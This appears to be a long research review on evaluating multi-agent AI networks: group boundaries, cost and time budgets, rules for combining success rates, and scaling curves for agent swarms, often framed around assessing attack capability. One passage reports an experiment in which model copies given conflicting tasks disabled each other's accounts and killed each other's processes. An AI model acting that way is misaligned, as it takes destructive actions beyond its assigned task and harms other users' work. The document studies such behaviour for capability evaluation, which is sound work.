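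Their scale has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. A graded scale suits networks better, because a network can add specialists one at a time and may never cross an obvious line between narrow and general.

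*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against one well-educated adult and explicitly rejects the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults as the standard. Its target is "human-level" AI, in contrast to "economy-level" AI. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, and tests them with tasks adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

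One could score a group by its best member's result in each domain. For GPT-4 and GPT-5 this gives 57%, the same as GPT-5 alone, because GPT-4 is ahead in none of the ten domains. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories, so neither could make up for the other's gap. These are old models, and an agent that specialises in audio or vision might add more, but the example shows that different agents don't necessarily have complementary skills.

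Hendrycks and colleagues would probably reject some of the ways networks cover gaps. They disable search and other external tools in their test of common sense, and they call the use of outside search to make up for unreliable memory a "capability contortion" that creates a brittle illusion of generality. They might say the same of a network in which one agent keeps files for the others. That is reasonable when studying the mind of a single model, but when assessing what a network can do, it leaves out much of the reason for building a network.

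In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and because testing the model alone would not represent the system in use. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also point out that if the system can look up the answers, a history test measures search rather than memory.

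Giving human participants the same tools as the network is meant to keep the comparison fair. But if those tools include hired agents, the participants could also delegate the whole task, and the test would mostly compare two ways of using the same marketplace. The result also depends on who the participants are. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In accounting, that is a much lower bar than the median accountant, so a network could meet their standard but not that of Morris and colleagues.

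### A universal test applied to groups

A more formal tradition avoids comparisons with humans. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) quotes Legg and Hutter's definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Other researchers turned this idea into the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which evaluators can stop at any moment. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues applied a version of the test to groups in *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016).

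Chmait and colleagues used agents that move around a grid, searching for an object called Good and avoiding one called Evil. Both objects follow repeating paths. An agent sees only its own cell and the neighbouring ones. It earns one point for sharing Good's cell and half a point for being next to it, and loses points near Evil in the same way. The group's score is the average over its members and over time. They used simple "local search" agents, which move to the best cell they can see, and an "oracle" that knows where Good will go next. They ran 1,000 trials of 50 steps each, on grids from roughly 10 by 10 to 30 by 30 cells.

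| Who took the test | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| One local search agent | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ten that pool what they see | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Ten that follow the oracle when they see it | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| The oracle alone | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Pooling observations raised the average about fivefold on the largest grid but by only 14% on the smallest, where a lone agent already did fairly well. So the same group can look like a collective on one task and a set of separate agents on another.

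The score for the agents that follow the oracle depends on whether the oracle counts as part of the group. Chmait and colleagues put it in the grid but did not count it as a member. Counting it would raise the group's score on the smallest grid from 0.57 to about 0.60, if it did as well there as it does alone. The ten followers could not have reached 0.57 without the oracle, so it belongs to the system by the removal criterion.

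Averaging members' scores is also a questionable way to score a group. It makes sense when every member collects its own points, but ten agents that write one report produce one result. An average can also hide a strong member. When Chmait and colleagues arranged agents in a hierarchy, with information flowing upwards, the agents at the top scored far above the group's average. For judging danger, the strongest member and the group's joint output matter more than the average. Chmait and colleagues regard their test as one of prediction, compression and search, and do not assume that it measures general intelligence. Its tiny programs are also very different from today's agents.

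### Cost and time limits

Evaluators need to set a budget as part of defining the system, because a network with unlimited money has no useful boundary. Suppose a human expert charges $100 an hour. With $5 per task, the clinic network's planner can buy three minutes of the expert's time. With $500 it can buy five hours, enough for the expert to do many of the tasks outright.

Morris and colleagues set no cost limit. They require only a demonstration that a system can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. Hendrycks and colleagues put affordability into a separate category, "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks more effectively and more cheaply than people. This separation may be harmless for a single model, but a network that can pay others can buy abilities it lacks.

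*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes numbered levels of AI, includes resources in the definition. To reach its "Baby AGI" level, a system must, among other conditions, gain at least a set amount of capability per unit of resource in several domains, and auditors must publish that amount in advance. The paper's numbers are only suggestions, but setting the threshold beforehand is a good idea because nobody can then change it after seeing the results.

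Comparisons between a group and a single agent need a time limit as well as a budget, because a single agent with the group's total budget may match the group on a task with no deadline but fail on an urgent one. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed throughout, noting that a system that fixes a bug in a minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. Speed matters at least as much in a cyberattack, where defenders are trying to respond.

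The length of a test can change which group does better. Chmait and colleagues found that, on a grid of about 20 by 20 cells, agents that bid for the right to lead the group were ahead for roughly the first 300 steps. After that, agents that followed the oracle were ahead. A 50-step test would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order for jobs that run well past 300 steps.

A useful verdict on the clinic network would therefore be, for example, that the company's three agents, with their repository and search tool but no hired agents or human help, solve 60 of the 100 tasks when allowed up to $5 and one hour per task. An attacker would not keep to those limits, so evaluators worried about danger should repeat the test with a much larger budget and with hired agents and people inside the boundary.

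## How do the abilities of the parts combine into the ability of the whole?

Evaluators would need much less testing if they could calculate a group's abilities from its members' scores. For a group of fixed size, simple rules of probability can do this, and each is exact when its assumptions hold. Real agents often break those assumptions, and attempts to find a better formula have had limited success.

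### Rules for combining success rates

In the table, $p_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ succeeds, $n$ is the number of steps, attempts or voters, and $c$ is the share of errors that a checker catches and repairs.

| Arrangement | Group's success rate | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best member does every task | $\max_i p_i$ | Agents that solve 50%, 45% and 40% of tasks | 50% |
| A router sends each task to an agent that can do it | Share of tasks that at least one agent can do | The same three agents, if their successes are unrelated | 84% |
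| A chain, in which every step must succeed | $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$ | Five steps at 90% each | 59% |
| A chain with a checker after each step | $\prod_i \left[1-(1-c)(1-p_i)\right]$ | The same five steps, with $c$ = 80% | 90% |
| Parallel attempts, with a verifier that makes no mistakes | $1-(1-p)^n$ | 60 attempts at 5% each | 95% |
| A majority vote | $\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ | Five voters, each right 70% of the time | 84% |

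The rule for chains shows how far a group can exceed its members. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and each of five specialists can do a different step 90% of the time but can never do the other four. Each specialist would score zero if tested alone on the whole attack, but together they would succeed 59% of the time, or 90% with the checker. Longer jobs fail more often. A fifty-step job succeeds only 36% of the time, even when each step succeeds 98% of the time.

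### Where the assumptions fail

The table's 84% assumes that the router always knows which agent can do a task. A router that chose among the three agents at random would solve 45% of the tasks, fewer than the best agent alone. The 84% also assumes that the agents' successes are unrelated, although a task that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. With the same individual scores, a perfect router would solve only 50% of the tasks if the weaker agents could do only tasks that the best one can also do, and 100% if at least one agent could do each task.

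Parallel attempts depend on the verifier even more than the earlier pair of agents depended on its reviewer, because at a 5% success rate most attempts are wrong. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong answers, only 34% of the answers it accepts are right. The 5% may also be an average over very different tasks. If a model can never solve half of the tasks and solves the other half 10% of the time, 60 attempts at each task will solve about 50% of them instead of 95%.

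Majority voting helps less when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose five voters all give the same wrong answer to one question in five, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the others. Each voter is right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if all their mistakes were independent. Adding voters can never raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, whereas with independent mistakes it would approach 100%.

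Independence is probably the first assumption to fail in practice, because operators often build groups from copies of one model. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) gives examples from experiments on groups of Anthropic's own models. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents flooded a job system that had limited capacity with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run Claude. These examples also don't show how often copies give the same wrong answer, which the voting rule depends on.

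The rules also assume that agents pass on what they know. Anthropic tested this by distributing the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance because there were only two options.

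Working on a shared product is harder still. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a computer game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents wrote hundreds of changes that often conflicted, and most were never added to the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs.

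*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study of eight language models, found that capability did not predict cooperation, even when the models lost nothing by helping and were instructed to help.

Agents may work against each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the other two. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

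### Groups and single agents on the same budget

How much these losses matter depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared groups with single agents on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. The researchers, from Google and MIT, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though only eight on two of the benchmarks. They arranged the models in five ways:

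- A *single* agent works alone.
- Three *independent* agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a *centralized* group, an orchestrator gives work to three agents and reviews what they return.
- In a *decentralized* group, three agents debate over several rounds.
- In a *hybrid* group, an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

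The 260 configurations each combined a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. All had the same tools and prompts, and the same total reasoning budget of about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per trial. The table gives average success rates, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
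| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

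Across all the benchmarks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Finance-Agent suits groups because its questions break into parts that agents can research at the same time, such as news, company filings and the effects on a firm's operations. Groups whose agents never exchanged messages still did 57% better on it than a single agent, so much of the gain probably came from researching more material.

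PlanCraft tasks are sequences of dependent steps. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In a centralized group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

These losses shouldn't reassure anyone worried about danger, because a person who wants the best result can use one agent for PlanCraft and a centralized group for financial analysis. The 17% score shows that independent agents were a bad choice for PlanCraft, but it doesn't measure the most that someone could achieve with the same models.

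Kim and colleagues also estimated that coordination failures amplify errors 17.2 times for independent agents, whose work nobody checks, and 4.4 times for centralized groups. These figures come from the records of each run and measure extra computational work, not the number of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents.

Groups whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The checker in the five-step chain repairs 80% of errors. If it repaired only 22.7%, the chain would succeed 67% of the time instead of 90%.

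### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, and the group still has to spend part of its budget on messages. They derived the number from an equation fitted to all 260 configurations. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

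$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at $P \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but the 0.236, which measures it, fails a stricter test that accounts for having only six benchmarks ($p = 0.105$). The term that passes this test shows that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do better, which does not establish saturation.

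The threshold also has exceptions in the table above. Decentralized groups beat the single agent on WorkBench, even though it already scored 62.9%, and centralized groups did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, even though it scored only 34.4%. But the threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each score came from only 20 tasks. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of the paper, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right.

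### What the fitted equation can forecast

The full equation also includes the model's general ability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). General ability and the numbers of tools and agents alone explain 36%. An earlier version, with four benchmarks and 180 configurations, explained 51%.

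Even so, the equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Picking the best arrangement takes only a correct ranking, and a forecast that is ten points too low for every arrangement still ranks them correctly. But the left-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the others.

In a harder test, Kim and colleagues used the equation to predict how three newer models would do on BrowseComp-Plus. All three had the same general-ability score, so the equation gave them the same forecast.

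| Arrangement | Forecast for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation wrongly selected the hybrid group every time. It also predicted that centralized and decentralized groups would do worse than a single agent, but they did better with all three models. An evaluator who relied on these predictions would have expected a surplus of at most four points, but the surplus was 14 points for both Gemini models.

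The equation may therefore help an engineer choose among familiar arrangements of three or four agents on familiar tasks, but it can't reliably forecast what a new network will achieve. Its coordination measures are averages for each arrangement, so a network gets the same forecast whether its orchestrator is good or poor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task is difficult, and that prompts written for each model might change the results.

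Mixing models in a group adds a further complication. In a small separate test, seven centralized groups of mixed models scored on average 12.6 points lower than groups using only the stronger model, while six decentralized mixed groups scored 2 points higher.

### A swarm with a large budget

The budget in these trials was also very small. Anthropic used 27 million tokens to test a swarm on finding security flaws, more than 5,000 times as many as the average trial used in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum, a list of 15 open-source software projects and instructions to review each other's findings. Another agent decided which findings were new and valid.

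A swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities. Independent agents running the same model found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, a third as many per token as the swarm. However, about half of the swarm's findings were outside the core code, to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token within the core code. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches.

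This is weak evidence that coordination makes agents more efficient, but the swarm's freedom to decide where to look may itself be an important advantage. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, real attacks probably benefit more from coordination and parallel work than this experiment did. That is plausible, since every agent can use a single way into a system. The members' ability also mattered, as a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities.

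### The search for a Reynolds number

Engineers can predict how air will flow around an aircraft by testing a small model in a wind tunnel. This works when the model has the same shape and the two flows have the same Reynolds number, a ratio that combines speed, size and the properties of the air. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Interaction Help?*, a working manuscript dated November 2026, looked for a similar shortcut for groups. They define the gain from interaction as

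$$G = \mathbb{E}[Q_I - Q_N],$$

the average difference in quality between a system whose members interact and a specified version of it whose members don't. They then asked whether a few numbers that describe a group could predict $G$.

One example shows that common statistical summaries aren't enough. An agent has to decide whether a hidden value is $+1$ or $-1$, and on its own it can only guess. It combines a message from a second agent with its own information to get a signal, then chooses $+1$ or $-1$ by the signal's sign, regardless of its strength.

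| | Signal points the right way | Signal points the wrong way | Accuracy | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 80% of the time, with strength 1/4 | 20% of the time, with strength 1 | 80% | +0.3 |
| Second case | 20% of the time, with strength 1 | 80% of the time, with strength 1/4 | 20% | −0.3 |

In both cases the average pull toward the right answer is zero, because $0.8 \times \tfrac14 = 0.2 \times 1$, and the average squared strength is 1/4. Wu and colleagues prove that the averages, correlations and similar statistics up to the third order are all identical. Any forecast based only on these statistics is therefore the same for both cases and off by at least 0.3 in one. The harm comes from the agent's fixed way of using messages. In the second case, an agent that knew the pattern could reverse the weak signals, follow the strong ones and always be right.

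In a second example, 16 agents in a ring each track their own changing quantity and smooth their estimates with their neighbours' estimates. Wu and colleagues constructed two tasks that match on six descriptive numbers but have gains of $+0.18$ and $-0.23$. Smoothing helps if neighbouring quantities tend to be alike, and hurts if they tend to be opposites.

They did find a law for a narrow class of these tracking networks. It predicts the gain from three numbers, which describe how fast the task changes, how noisy the observations are and how strongly the agents influence each other. Its largest error across 18 networks of 18 to 72 agents was about 0.002. But they had built those networks to satisfy the law's assumptions, and when they relaxed the assumptions, the law sometimes got even the sign of the gain wrong.

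The study also tested neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all run the same small neural network and exchange information with their neighbours. The law for tracking networks didn't apply to these, so the study predicted the gain from summary statistics of the system's errors. With 512 trial runs, this prediction had a typical error of 0.014, while measuring the gain directly in the same runs, by comparing the system with and without interaction, had an error of 0.009.

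None of these experiments involved language models, and no outside group has replicated them. But the counterexamples are mathematical, so they rule out a universal formula based on those particular descriptions. A narrower rule might still work for a single kind of network, such as teams of coding agents on familiar projects.

### How loosely component scores limit a group

Single agents averaged 34.9% on Finance-Agent and 34.4% on Terminal-Bench. Centralized groups built from mostly the same models scored 63.1% on Finance-Agent and 27.8% on Terminal-Bench. An evaluator could not have predicted this difference from the single agents' scores alone.

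The strongest member's score is still a lower bound on the group's ability, but an upper bound is much harder to find. If a group only assigns each whole task to one member, it can't solve a task that every member would fail. A group that divides tasks among its members isn't limited in this way, as the example of the five specialists with scores of zero shows. Testing members on individual steps would help, but evaluators would first have to guess how the group will divide the work.

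The most reliable approach is to test the group in several arrangements, alongside single agents and a group that can't communicate, and to keep the best result. This needs many more tasks than evaluators usually set. Measuring the difference between two arrangements' success rates to within five percentage points takes about 770 tasks per arrangement, if both succeed about half the time and each gets different tasks. Giving both the same tasks can reduce this number. Kim and colleagues used between 20 and 100 tasks per configuration. Results for four agents also may not hold for forty.

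## Does collective capability grow smoothly or jump as a network grows?

If a network's ability grows smoothly with its size, evaluators can test small networks, extrapolate the results and prepare before a larger one crosses a threshold. They would not get that warning if ability jumped. Most experiments so far show growth that slows as the network gets bigger, and in some, large networks do worse than medium-sized ones. Abilities can still appear suddenly, and whether evaluators could predict this depends on the cause.

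### Effective team size

Ten people who have compared notes provide less independent evidence than ten strangers. Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied to groups of language models. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' answers, $N$ agents are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

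independent ones. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8.

The correlation may change as the group grows, so they model it as $\rho = cN^{-\beta}$, which gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+c\,(N-1)\,N^{-\beta}}.$$

Here $c$ describes how alike the agents' answers are, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that likeness fades as the group grows. If $\beta$ is 0, the likeness never fades, and the effective size can't exceed $1/c$, no matter how many agents join. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly. It grows in proportion to the number of agents only when $\beta$ reaches 1. The name comes from Maximilien Ringelmann, who found more than a century ago that people pulling together each pull less hard than they do alone.

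Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small models. Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice after reading the others' answers. On arithmetic word problems, this debate gave $c = 0.57$ and $\beta \approx 0$. When agents reread only their own answers, or answers to unrelated questions, $c$ was between 0.33 and 0.43 and $\beta$ was about 0.25. The table uses the lower value, $c = 0.33$. The figures for 100 and 1,000 agents are extrapolations.

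| Agents | Worth, after debate | Worth, without peer influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 16.8 |

With $c = 0.43$, the last figure falls from 17 to 13. One thousand agents is 33 times the largest group in the experiment, so these figures are uncertain. But when fitted to groups of two, three and five agents, the formula predicted the results for groups of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%.

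Effective size counts distinct answers, whether or not they are right. On the word problems, wrong answers scatter over many different numbers, so much of the variety without debate comes from errors. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often agents were right or wrong together, the effective size hit a ceiling in every arrangement. Agreement isn't always a loss, since agents that all give the right answer are also perfectly correlated. Still, copies of one model clearly agree a lot. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, their answers had a correlation of about 0.97 before any discussion. Among the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling.

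These agents all answered the same short question, so the formula describes how quickly their opinions become redundant. It doesn't apply to a network whose members do different parts of a job.

### Groups that get too big

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that accuracy can rise with group size, peak and then fall. One to eight copies of a model took turns in a discussion, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent wrote the final answer. Adding agents didn't help models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it sometimes helped models about ten times larger. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight, in a version of the test that kept the amount of text constant. However, each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the drop from four agents to eight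 is a difference of four answers out of 51.

Stronger evidence of decline comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which ranged from speeding up code for graphics chips to exploiting a web browser. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, and teammates shared a forum but had no roles or manager. On four of the tasks they also tried single teams of up to 100 agents. Scores rose unevenly with size, then fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four. They made few runs at the largest sizes, but splitting the same 100 agents into ten separate teams improved the result on each of these tasks by 8% to 30%.

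The reason is partly statistical. An automatic scorer checked every attempt, so only the best one counted. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ independent attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma a_n,$$

where $a_n$ is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula then gives about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 is only one attempt, so it can expect no more than its own average. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or single agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

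Because $a_n$ grows very slowly but never falls, an operator who can recognise the best result can avoid the losses of an oversized team by splitting it up. What such an operator can achieve should therefore grow smoothly, and a test of one large team would underestimate it. On the browser task, which scores progress towards a working exploit on a 16-point scale, the average rose from 3.75 for a single agent to 5.40 for a team of ten.

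In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents building a web application from 1 to 32 to find the most economical group size. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but this is a poor measure of resource use because an idle agent would lower the average. The total number of tokens rose throughout the range.

In 2024, Qian and colleagues got a more encouraging result by connecting hundreds of agents, and eventually more than a thousand, in a structure that passed information only between neighbours. As Li and colleagues describe it, performance followed a logistic curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then flattens. Later tests don't support this as a general rule. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted a logistic curve to their small groups, and its predictions for larger ones were off by at least 68% on average.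 A logistic curve also never falls, so it can't describe the drop in scores for the largest teams in the tests above. But none of these tests used Qian and colleagues' structure, which avoids having every agent read everything.

### A thousand agents as a way to spend tokens

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, treats a swarm as another way to improve performance by using more tokens. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 475*, quotes his main result that using ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as giving one agent $10^\lambda$ times as many tokens, which is three to five times as many. Economists use $\lambda$, the "stepping on toes" parameter, to describe how much people get in each other's way when more of them join a task. At $\lambda = 1$, they don't interfere at all.

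In Ord's example, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time. This corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, because $4^{0.5} = 2$.

If $\lambda$ stays between 0.5 and 0.7 up to 1,000 agents, a swarm of that size would match a single agent that uses 32 to 126 times as many tokens as each member. The swarm would finish 32 to 126 times sooner than that agent but use 8 to 32 times as many tokens in total. The effect on a test score is smaller. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds five points, 1,000 agents would gain between 7.5 and 10.5 points, while one agent with 1,000 times the tokens would gain 15.

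In an October 2026 essay, Naam concludes that adding agents mainly speeds up work and does much less to solve harder problems. He is arguing against forecasts in which millions of AI researchers set off an explosion in AI capability. One such forecast assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam points out that the number of agents needed to double output depends heavily on how output scales. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many.

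Naam interprets the evidence as showing that gains from larger teams are logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents adds at most a fixed amount. Ord's figures appear to show larger gains, but the two are compatible because Ord counts equivalent tokens and Naam counts problems solved. Naam also says there is less experimental data than he would like, and he would change his view if the results changed.

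The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *Why agent swarms could be the next 'scaling law'* (2026) that Anthropic's tests, described in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, showed the biggest gain between one agent and ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

A constant $\lambda$ can't hold for every task, because some steps have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates swarms on maps of tasks in which a step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. Suppose a job has 100 steps of one hour each, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 20. One agent needs 100 hours, and no swarm can finish in under 20, so even 1,000 agents are at most five times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies similar reasoning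 to research as a whole, arguing that forecasts need to consider how much effort people can use at once as well as how much they have.

Gradual gains in speed can also produce something close to a jump in what a network can do. Suppose an attack takes one agent 100 hours, and the defenders will fix the vulnerability after 24. The network needs to work about 4.2 times as fast as one agent, which takes 8 agents if $\lambda$ is 0.7 and 18 if it is 0.5. Smaller networks fail, although each extra agent shortens the attack.

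### The case for large swarms

Swarms may offer more than speed, because a single agent has a limited context window however long it works. GPT-5.6 Sol's holds a million tokens, and beyond that point a lone agent has to compress its own notes. Ord acknowledges that his curves leave this limit out. He guesses that a lone agent's performance would rise more slowly past it, which would make large swarms look better on very long jobs.

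Understanding AI also cites a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, in which groups scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time. On one task, only the group reached the end. The gains were largest on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. Much AI research and many cyberattacks also fit this description.

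Shorter tasks give a different result. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a single agent and a three-role team each solved 73.9% of 134 household tasks in a text game, even though the team used two to three times as much computing. *PACE* (2026) compares ways to use computing and re-examines an experiment on questions that take several steps of reasoning. With 100 tokens of thinking, too few for either side to finish its reasoning, debating agents led single agents by about 8 points. With 1,000 tokens or more, single agents led by 2 to 4 points.

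Most of these experiments used models trained to work alone. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that messages from peers used to distract such models. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying mainly on clever prompts to organise agents and start training them to cooperate, as OpenAI now does.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of such training. A single model with 120 billion parameters played every agent in an organisation, where a "CEO" hired up to eight specialists and they all shared files and a message board. Each run had a time limit, which made it worthwhile to work in parallel. The training then rewarded the whole organisation for its joint result, without estimating each agent's contribution.

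On a test of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, the organisation of nine agents scored 39.0%, against 23.8% for the same model working alone. It beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. The gains were largest on knowledge work that agents could divide up, but organisations did not help on coding.

However, a single agent with the same number of tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. Zarov and colleagues calculate that the organisation would reach similar scores in about a third of the time. On a set of long tasks, organisations with two or four hires started slowly because they had to recruit and plan, but they overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test. Organisations may therefore have an advantage beyond the extra tokens, but it is modest at nine agents.

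Nobody has published a comparable curve for thousands of agents. Brown says that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as the 10,000 that OpenAI ran on a famous mathematics problem, and that OpenAI had not checked because such runs are expensive.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

A smooth improvement can look like a jump if the test gives no credit for partial success. In a job of 50 steps that must all succeed, a small improvement in the success rate of each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing the job.

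| Success rate per step | Steps that succeed, out of 50 | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 94% | 47 | 4.5% |
| 96% | 48 | 13% |
| 98% | 49 | 36% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

Suppose a network works on jobs with many steps, and adding agents to check the work raises the success rate per step by two percentage points at a time. The per-step rate rises steadily, but an evaluator who records only finished jobs will see almost none as that rate goes from 90% to 94%, and then a sudden increase.

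Researchers have debated the same question about single models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, and called them emergent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. An exact-match score marks an arithmetic answer wrong if one digit is off. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked smooth.

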